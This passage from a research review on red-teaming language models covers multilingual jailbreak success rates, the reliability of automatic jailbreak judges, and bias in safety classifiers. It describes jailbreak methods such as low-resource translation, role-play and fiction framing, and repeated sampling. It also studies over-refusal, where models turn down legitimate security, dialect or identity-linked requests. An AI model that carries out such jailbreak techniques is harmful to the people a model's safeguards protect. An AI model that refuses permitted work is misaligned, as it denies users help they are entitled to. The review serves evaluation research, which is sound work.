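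Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but this comparison can't show that. Attack success rose by 15 points even in English, where no translation was needed, when people replaced the automated program. Unlike the program, human testers could adapt to each answer, which may explain most of the gain in every language. Either way, the automated test made the models look safer than they were.

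Other studies give mixed evidence on whether rarer languages are more dangerous. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. High-resource languages were safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones, perhaps because a model has to understand an elaborate prompt before the prompt can mislead it. The 2026 review, by contrast, cites a study in which attacks in Polish succeeded significantly more often than attacks in English, and another covering 12 Indic languages, in which safety was lower for languages with less available text. In the Indic study, a rigid answer format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks, so a team that counted only refusals would have overestimated the models' safety.

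The exact rates are probably out of date, since models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku are no longer current, but the general problem remains. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) still warned that safety training can degrade in languages other than English, particularly low-resource ones and mixtures of languages.

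Testers who work down a list of languages can easily overlook mixtures of them. People in Singapore may switch between English, Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that existing tests often ignore this. Speakers of the tested languages are also useful after the attack. In a joint exercise by several governments, they found errors in the automated scoring, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

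### Whose permission does a language need?

Testing in more languages also creates an ethical problem, because security researchers and language researchers have different customs about consent. Lent and colleagues explain that security researchers are expected to get permission before testing someone else's online system, but not before testing software on their own machines. Researchers who work on low-resource languages increasingly seek consent from the community that speaks the language. Attacking a private copy of a model in Tibetan would follow the security custom but might still violate the custom of seeking the community's consent.

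Speakers of a tested language have a strong interest in the tests, since they may use the models and criminals may target them. But anyone with a translation tool can exploit a weakness in that language, so fixing it also benefits everyone else. The speakers may still bear most of the burden, because their language could become known as a way to jailbreak models, and a developer could respond by refusing more of their ordinary requests. The Belmont commission had a similar concern about the ward patients, who bore much of the burden of research that mainly benefited others.

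Lent and colleagues recommend working with representatives of the community, but they also warn that waiting for consent could leave speakers exposed. It is often unclear who can represent a community. Reddit's moderators could speak for their forum, but nobody can speak for everyone who uses Kiswahili, so a paid translator's consent to do the work does not cover the millions of other speakers.

Researchers can partly avoid the conflict by deciding whether to publish separately from whether to tell the developer. They should report a dangerous flaw to the developer immediately, because delay mainly hurts people who speak the language. They can wait to publish a collection of attacks in that language until they have consulted community organisations, which can also suggest harms to test and check whether the fix blocks normal conversation. If those organisations object, the researchers could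 publish the result without the prompts. If consultation would take months and attackers are already using the flaw, the researchers may have to warn the public first.

### Who attacks

Different testers can get very different results from the same models. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, the success rates of the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, and those of the three isiXhosa speakers from 37% to 74%. If the study had used only one tester for each of these languages, as it did for Kiswahili, the models could have looked either fairly resistant or very vulnerable, depending on the tester.

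It seems natural to recruit testers from the group that a harm affects, because they know the insults and stereotypes. In South Korea, people often look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to make chatbots produce this stereotype. The testers drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, used what older students had said about parents who hire only graduates of prestigious universities. In 45-minute sessions, the group made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful.

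The testers' distress rose sharply (by about 1.1 standard deviations), and they came away feeling that others valued their group less, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Kim's team had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, but still recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 testers. Some testers also felt that they were protecting people like themselves, and 14 said the session was too short. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, so a team that stopped after 20 minutes would probably have found much less.

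The Korean study had no outside testers for comparison, so it can't show that members of a group find more failures. Weidinger's team had members of each targeted group carry out half the attacks on that group and outsiders the rest, and found no significant difference in success. However, race and gender stereotypes are widely known, whereas a foreigner might never think to ask about Korean universities. Recruiting attackers from the affected group therefore seems most useful when testing for local prejudices. For widely known ones, outsiders can do much of the attacking, which would spare members of the group some distress.

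### Who decides what is harmful

The background of the raters made a clearer difference. The STAR exercise had 313 participants and produced 8,360 conversations. Raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters from the targeted group also objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

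Experts and the public also disagree. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts in 34% of cases. In most of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help if the team takes a majority vote. If 35% of people would consider a conversation unsafe, a panel of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 28% of the time. A panel of 104 would almost never do so, because a larger panel reproduces the majority view more reliably. If the 35% are mostly members of the group that the chatbot insulted, the vote discards the judgments the team most needs.

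Sorting raters by a single characteristic can hide differences too. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings, but the combination did. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more risks than men, while among Asian raters women reported fewer. A team that recruited equal numbers of men and women could still get different results depending on the recruits' race.

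These differences don't show which raters are right. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measured how closely each group's ratings followed the severity of a violation. For bias, Black and Latinx raters followed it most closely, but the standard for severity came from expert guidelines, which may have reflected those groups' experiences more than others'. Some disagreement also comes from confusion about the rules. Raters in the STAR exercise disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rules, which clearer instructions could have settled.

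When two raters disagreed widely, Weidinger's team showed both raters' reasons to a third person from the same group, who gave a rating and an explanation. The team kept all three ratings, which is better than averaging them because a reader can see what the dispute was about. A developer still has to decide whether to block the answer, but can see, for example, that most members of the targeted group objected and most other people did not.

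Replacing human raters with models can hide people's disagreement about what is harmful. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were, and they typically agreed with one another more than human raters did. The models may share blind spots.

### When a model writes the attacks

Automated red-teaming is cheap and spares people some unpleasant work, but the program can settle on one trick. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model to attack another model and rewarded it only for success. Tava measured how varied the attacks remained. For each forbidden request b, a program calculated the average distance in meaning, d, between pairs of attacks on that request. Adding these up over all requests and comparing the trained attacker with the untrained one gives the share of variety that the attacker kept:

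diversity retained = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

After 24 updates, the attacker had kept 61% to 63% of its original variety in each of three runs, while its first-try success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A team that tracked only the attack success rate would have thought its testing was improving, even though the range of attacks was shrinking.

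Tava reports that the experiment was stopped partly for budget reasons and after interim results had already shown the expected loss of variety. Because variety rose as well as fell during training, this makes the final margins of error less reliable than they look. Red teams have the same problem when they stop as soon as they have enough failures for a report, or as soon as a product has passed. They can avoid it by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

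The obvious remedy is to reward variety too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from trying this. In one case, the attacker became slightly less successful on the kinds of target it had trained on but more successful on new ones. With some settings, training collapsed for no clear reason.

Another approach is to give the attacker more varied starting material. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that attackers trained by trial and error had produced a limited range of successful attacks, and used more than 50,000 harmful requests from the internet to broaden the search, though those requests still reflect what people online thought to ask.

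A diversity score has the same limit. Tava's covers 26 requests from AdvBench, so it can show that the attacker is repeating itself on those requests, but not that AdvBench omits a harm. The score can also miss repeated methods. A program that compares meanings may rate ten role-plays as varied because they are set in different workplaces, even though they all use the same trick. A person should therefore read a sample of the attacks and count the methods.

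### Harmful prompts that name real groups

A generated attack may also contain a stereotype about who is dangerous. A model asked to write a convincing message from a would-be bomber may invent a Muslim man, and one asked for a message from a fraudster may invent a Nigerian. How often this happens is an open question, but a team can check its own prompts by counting the names, nationalities and religions attached to each crime. Developers use attack prompts to train their defences, so a safety classifier could learn to treat a Muslim or Nigerian name as a warning sign.

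Most of these prompts don't need to mention a real group. For example, the team can delete the requester's religion from a prompt that tests whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. If the team suspects that religion affects the answer, it can send the same request several times, changing only the religion, and compare the results.

Tests for hate speech have to name real groups. A model has learned no stereotypes about an invented people, so it could pass a test that uses one and still readily insult a real group. The choice of groups then affects the result. Weidinger's team assigned combinations of race and gender at random, which spread the attacks fairly evenly, except that groups for which it couldn't recruit enough matching raters, including non-binary people and Asian men, got less testing.

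A paper about such tests can usually report counts and describe the type of insult without printing the worst examples. Members of the insulted group may want to see some of these examples to judge whether the researchers understood the harm, and the researchers can share them privately on request.

### Publishing what the search covered

Readers can only interpret a low failure count if they know where the testers looked. A red team can tell them with a coverage table. This one uses invented results for a single chatbot:

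| Harm | Language | Testers | Distinct attempts | Failures | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | English | 12, half from the groups named | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Hate speech | Kiswahili | 1 native speaker | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Dangerous medical advice | English | 4 doctors | 100 | 2 | 6% |
| Dangerous medical advice | Kiswahili | None | 0 | Not tested | Unknown |

The team could truthfully write in a summary that the chatbot failed in only two of 410 attempts, but the table shows that this is no reason to let a Kiswahili-speaking clinic use it. Nonsensical exchanges should not count as attempts, or bad translation will again make the chatbot seem safe.

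A large system has too many combinations of harm, language and group to test them all. Twenty harms, 30 languages and ten groups make 6,000 combinations, and 300 attempts at each would come to 1.8 million. A team has to concentrate on the combinations where the damage could be greatest and test a random sample of the others, and it should report how it chose.

The table also shows attackers what has not been tested. For most harms this adds little risk, since attackers can try a language such as Kiswahili without seeing the table. For weapons, the team could give the full table to the developer and an outside examiner, and publish only the number of languages tested.

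A list of harms leaves out any that nobody thought of, so some testers should work without one. The team should also regularly compare the harms it tests for with the ones users complain about. If advice makes up 30% of the complaints but 1% of the attempts, the next round of testing should include more attempts involving advice.

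## When do automatic judges give biased results?

People can read a few hundred answers, but a large test produces many thousands, so researchers usually use an automatic judge to decide which answers count as failures. If the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in another, or about one company's model than about others, the results can show a false difference in safety or hide a real one.

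### Four ways to score an answer

Imagine that a tester asks the bakery's assistant for the secret ginger cake recipe and it replies, "Of course! Mix the ingredients and bake until done." The assistant hasn't refused, but it hasn't revealed the recipe either.

Keyword matching, the method that needs the least computation, looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer without them as a successful attack, even if the answer is gibberish. It also misses successful attacks in which the model apologises first and then gives the harmful instructions in full.

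A trained classifier is a model that has learned to sort answers by training on examples that people labelled. It uses more than an answer's opening words, but it may classify an answer as useful help because its tone is unpleasant, and it can do badly on answers unlike its examples.

Researchers can also give a general language model a written rubric. An influential one is StrongREJECT, published in 2024, whose creators had found that many apparent jailbreaks were "empty", meaning that the model hadn't refused but had said little of use. The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

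score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 1. The bakery assistant's reply might get ratings of 1 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, which give an overall score of 0.25, below the 0.5 cut-off that some researchers use. This rubric can still give high scores to detailed, confident instructions that don't work.

Human raters are the usual standard for checking the other three methods, although they are slow and expensive and disagree about what is harmful.

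The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers translated 50 forbidden requests into low-resource languages and tried them on three open-weight models. The attack succeeded in 96% of cases according to keyword matching, 63% according to a trained classifier and 3% according to a language model using StrongREJECT's rubric. The researchers then read the 50 answers that a scoring model had picked from one of the three models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Without human labels for the rest, we can't tell whether 3% is right, but 96% is almost certainly far too high.

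The rubric judge wasn't always stricter than the classifier. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a success rate of 37% under the rubric judge and 0% under the classifier.

### Checking judges against people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of English answers that people had already labelled. On the first set, of 400 answers, JADES did best. It agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with 89.5% agreement. Judges that used a language model to give a single overall verdict did worse. JADES's creators had built the first set, which may have favoured it, but it came first on the other set too.

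Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In Mu's second set, only 73 of 330 attacks succeeded, so labeling every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate. One judge was 85.5% accurate, yet more than a third of the attacks it labeled successful had failed.

Other tests found larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 answers, of which people considered about 45% harmful. Gao's figures imply that a trained classifier would have put the attack success rate at 53%, while three small language models would have put it at 36%, 8% and 3%. The small models were given only a short prompt, and Mu's results suggest that a larger model with a better rubric is much more accurate.

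Gao also tested whether writing style affects the verdict by adding one sentence of refusal before harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. The three language models then reversed their verdict on 39% to 88% of the jailbreaks they had previously caught, while the classifier almost never did. A chatbot that habitually apologises before complying could therefore look much safer than one that complies without apologising. The added refusal also misled a human checker twice.

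*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging results. People labeled 6,642 answers that an automatic StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they were told to count faulty advice as harmful if the model was trying to comply. Four other judges then scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and many of their results were close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

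These answers were harder to judge than usual, because one judge had already wrongly flagged the harmless ones. The four judges would probably do better on ordinary answers, most of which are plain refusals. But a published success rate counts only flagged answers as successes, so only wrongly flagged answers inflate it.

Automatic judges can also undercount successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the methods behind FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, checks an automatic evaluator against 600 human labels. The evaluator wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those involving cyberattacks. If 30% of attacks succeeded in each field, this evaluator would report about 20% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity, plus a few false alarms, so a model could seem safer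 in biology, where a mistake might be deadliest.

### How a judge's mistakes become bias

A judge's effect on the results depends on two numbers. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship:

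observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

In an invented example, a chatbot's true attack success rate is 10% in English, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The measured success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and half of those successes are false. In a second language, the true rate and the detection rate are the same, but the judge works less well in that language and its false-alarm rate is 25%. The measured rate rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 31.5%. The chatbot looks far less safe in the second language, although only the judge's false-alarm rate differs.

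In a third language, the chatbot really is more dangerous, with a true rate of 30%. The judge often misses harmful advice in this language, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of only 5%. It therefore reports a rate of 18.5%, almost the same as in English.

These mistakes would harm people who had no part in the test. A developer that believed the 31.5% might tighten its filters in the second language, which would block more of its speakers' ordinary requests to fix a problem they didn't have. Speakers of the third language would be worse off, because their chatbot would fail three times as often as it does in English and the developer would see no reason to repair it. A researcher who publishes either figure without checking the judge is partly responsible for the harm.

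An automatic judge can give biased results even when it is equally accurate for each system. Chouldechova's team describes two systems that attackers break half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are mostly missed attacks on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

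### Do judges do worse in some languages?

In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked GPT-4.1's verdicts on 1,500 answers in six African languages. The model's verdicts matched theirs about 80% of the time in Kiswahili but less than 60% of the time in Yorùbá and Igbo.

Akinode's team also gave the judge a third option besides "jailbroken" and "refused", which was "deflected", for answers that missed the point, usually because the chatbot hadn't understood the question. When the team switched from English to African languages, GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 56% to 18% and its jailbreaks fell slightly, from 40% to 38%, while deflected answers rose from 4% to 44%. Counting every answer except a refusal as a jailbreak would have given rates of 82% in the African languages and 44% in English. The exact percentages are uncertain because native speakers often disagreed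 with the judge.

Automatic judges do better in some widely spoken languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) between an automatic judge and native speakers of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average of 0.63 across South Asian languages. Part of the gap may come from the labels. The *IndicSafeEval* figures cover a choice between safe and unsafe, while the *IndicSafe* raters could also choose "ambiguous" or "refusal", and some of their disagreements with the judge were about borderline answers.

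Translating answers into English before an automatic judge reads them can change its verdict. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled more Igbo and Kiswahili answers harmful when it read them in English translation than when it read the originals. Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that judging was more accurate without translation, but they didn't test Igbo or Kiswahili. Researchers therefore need to check whether translation makes judging more accurate for each language they study.

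### Correcting the rate

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can work backwards from the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. For English in the example, it gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, which is right. The table shows why each language needs its own error rates:

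| | English | Second language | Third language |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Observed rate | 18% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| Corrected with the judge's error rates in English | 10% | 26.9% | 10.6% |
| Corrected with its error rates in that language | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Error rates from English barely improve the estimate for the second language and worsen the estimate for the third. The only way to find the right error rates is to have people who know the language label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's.

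The same applies to comparisons between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had automatic judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge could hardly tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better with the other model's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using a single set of error rates, the weaker model came out ahead with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies when judges score jailbreaks instead of exam answers.

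A small sample of human labels isn't enough. With 100 labelled failures in the second language, the measured false-alarm rate would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, and the corrected success rate could range from 0% to 20%. With 1,000 labelled failures, the corrected rate would fall between about 6% and 14%, assuming the detection rate is known exactly. Lee's team provides a margin of error that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and a way to decide how many successes and how many failures to label.

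No number of labels can make the correction reliable when the judge is very poor. Gao's weakest model caught only 6% of jailbreaks, so the denominator in the correction is close to zero, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

### Judges from the same family

Companies often use their own models to grade safety tests. Chouldechova's team cites evidence that language models favour their own output, which could make a company's model look safer when the judge is another model from the same company.

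Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* experiment was designed to reveal bias in automatic judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges, and each judge scored every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A jailbreak counted only if at least two judges gave it 4 or more. If a judge wrongly scored its own model's answer below 4, the jailbreak therefore still counted unless another judge also scored it below 4.

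All three judges agreed on all four jailbreaks. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which didn't affect the success rate. Fifteen conversations were too few to tell whether the judges favoured themselves. Owiredu-Ashley argues that the panel prevented errors that a single judge would have made in other rounds, but nobody labelled the answers by hand, so we don't know whether the outvoted judge was wrong.

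Judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some types of request, yet consistently disagreed with people on them. By contrast, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that, across several languages, each judge was fairly consistent with itself, but different judges seemed to use different definitions of safety. Leaving out any judge related to the target is an easy precaution, but only human labels can show whether the remaining judges are right.

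### Unchecked labels and unnamed versions

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) looked for nine common mistakes in 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper contained at least one. Eight papers relied throughout on labels that a model produced and nobody checked, and six did so in part. More than half of these papers discussed the problem.

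A more common mistake was failing to say exactly which model the researchers had used. This affected 53 papers throughout, and none of the papers discussed it. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and Evertz's team found that one version caught 82% of hateful posts in a test while another caught 41%. If such a model served as the judge, an update could halve its detection rate and make a chatbot seem safer than before. Human labels collected for one version of a judge may therefore be useless for the next.

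The attack success rate also depends on the version of the target model. The same set of attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another.

### Unequal attempts and the best result

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison between attacks is unfair if one gets more tries. Chouldechova's team re-examined a study in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the 2023 suffix attack. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, while the suffix attack had one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time on each try would almost always succeed at least once.

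The team also sent an old Llama model plain forbidden requests, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers more random. With 50 tries per request, the model gave at least one forbidden answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one had an 88% success rate against the same model, with a slightly different judge. Real attackers can try as often as they like, so testing with many attempts is reasonable, but a new jailbreak should have to work better than repeating the plain request.

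*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a case in which two attacks switched rank when the limits on how many answers they could collect changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers and the science-fiction attack had one. When each could collect at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

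The attacking model can also treat targets unequally. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, it refused three times to write an attack, each time in a conversation with Gemini. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than it should have, which partly explains its lower jailbreak rate.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If its false-alarm rate is only 1% per answer, a chatbot that never complies still has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This may explain why, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates many answers and keeps the most harmful-looking one seemed strongest against one model but came last once the researchers allowed for false alarms. Researchers who report the best of many answers need to measure the judge's errors on the whole procedure, because error rates for single answers will be too low.

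Choosing which attack to report creates a similar bias. Suppose researchers try ten attacks on 50 requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 73% chance that at least one will score 16% or more by luck. A paper that reports only that attack will exaggerate the danger, while a company can understate it by advertising its model's result against the weakest attack. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the judge and the number of attempts before they start, publishing the results for every attack they tried, and running the most successful attack again on new requests.

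## How can defences built from attack data treat some users unfairly?

Developers train safety classifiers partly on attacks that researchers have reported. A successful attack can therefore lead a classifier to wrongly block requests from people who have nothing in common with the attacker except the way they write.

### How a defence learns the wrong signal

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of successful jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Role-play appears in 40% of the jailbreaks and 2% of the ordinary requests. In this training data, 95% of role-play requests are attacks (0.40 / 0.42), so the classifier learns to treat role-play as strong evidence of an attack. In real use, perhaps one request in 10,000 is malicious. If the 40% and 2% rates still hold, only about one role-play request in 500 is an attack, and the rest come from people such as novelists and teachers.

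The same thing can happen with an identity word, a dialect or the vocabulary of a profession. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the research that first documented the problem, in filters for toxic comments. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that words naming a group can become false signals of toxicity if they appear disproportionately often in the abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. Some of this bias came from the people who labelled the data. Labellers called a tweet offensive significantly less often when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

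In a later test, four hate-speech detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this gap to training data, where harmless swearing is common but friendly uses of slurs are rare.

Newer classifiers can learn to tell some of these cases apart. XSTest, a standard test, contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that one recent classifier wrongly flagged only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions. But XSTest is well known, and a classifier that does well on it may still misjudge questions written in a dialect.

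### Dialects, languages and identity words

For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects, producing 23,080 pairs with the same content. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. In one pair, both versions described a photograph of an unmade bed, but the toxicity score went from 0.07 to 0.69, above the filter's cut-off of 0.5.

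The same filter flagged harmless requests in Indian English about as often as in Standard American English, and flagged those in Jamaican English less often. OpenAI's moderation tool caught slightly fewer harmful requests in African American and Jamaican English than in Standard American English. To check whether the first filter was reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added typing errors to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. They concluded that the filters were responding to the dialects themselves. A language model wrote the dialect versions, so the rates for real speakers may differ.

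Sabadin's team tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless statements that resemble hate speech and on hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing. A larger version of one safety model, Qwen3Guard, was much better than a small version at telling the two apart in nine of the languages, but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written with Latin letters. The larger version missed 9% to 24% of the hateful statements in the nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. A developer that looked only at the average would see a clear improvement, though people writing in Arabic or Latin-script Hindi got almost none of it. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection software, but the systems and test statements are public, so others can check the results.

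Identity words also still seem to affect what safety models flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety models on sentences from the web. The models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% and 21.5% respectively. These rates are high because an older filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison. The sentences were also not matched pairs, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their other content. Two students read a sample and would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the safety models flagged in it. The sample contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure probably exaggerates the error rate in ordinary text.

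Defences can also protect some groups better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often models refuse requests that target different groups. Models refused most often when requests targeted Jews or Muslims and least often when they targeted Taoists. A developer could produce this gap by training only on attacks against the groups its red team thought of.

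### What users say about themselves

A chatbot may also treat people differently because of what they tell it about themselves. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users. The model was more likely to refuse forbidden requests from younger, female and Asian-American users, and even the user's favourite American football team affected how often it refused.

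Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested separately how models respond to a user's stated identity and to the user's dialect. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two open-weight models asked to complete sentences about subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race, the models almost never refused, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. A developer would have needed to test for both stated identity and dialect to find both problems.

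The effect of identity on refusals may be shrinking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to answer as members of various groups, then gave them harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time as a Black person, 12.3% as a white person and 4.2% as an able-bodied person. Because the first two figures are close, much of the effect may come from any mention of race. An old Llama model refused 87% of the offensiveness ratings, while a much newer one refused 0.1%. But newer Gemma models, made by Google, refused more than older ones, and the researchers concluded that the choice of model and task mattered more than the identity.

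### When defenders sound like attackers

People who defend computer networks use the same words as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them.

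The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Some of the requests with security words may have looked more dangerous for other reasons. A blocklist can't explain the pattern, because the presence of such words predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by removing a few words from a list.

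Students who explained that they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often than everyone else (21.8% against 11.6%). When Campbell's team removed these explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. If so, attackers' false claims make it harder for people who really do have permission to get help by saying so.

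### Ten million requests

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate users when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

Now suppose that one group sends a tenth of the legitimate requests, and that the classifier's false-alarm rate is three times higher for this group:

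| | Legitimate requests | False-alarm rate | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 999,900 | 3% | 29,997 |
| Everyone else | 8,999,100 | 1% | 89,991 |

The group sends 10% of the legitimate requests but receives 25% of the false refusals. If false refusals are independent, a member who sends 50 legitimate requests has a 78% chance of at least one, compared with 39% for someone outside the group who sends the same number. The overall false refusal rate is only 1.2%, so a company that publishes only that figure would appear to have a small problem.

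In the original example, the classifier blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. If each false refusal wastes ten minutes, other people lose about 17 hours for every harmful request stopped. That loss is worth accepting to prevent a deadly epidemic, but not to prevent a rude poem.

### The safety margin

Developers can make a classifier catch more attacks by having it flag requests that look less suspicious. Anthropic does this deliberately by blocking a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may only get requests within the margin past the classifier. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

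The margin covers much of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic says this work tends to be defensive, but still blocks "a large fraction" of it. In response to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, the company added a classifier that flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, even though it lists debugging as a benign use. Programmers who had no connection with the attack therefore bear part of the burden of a defence built from a report of it.

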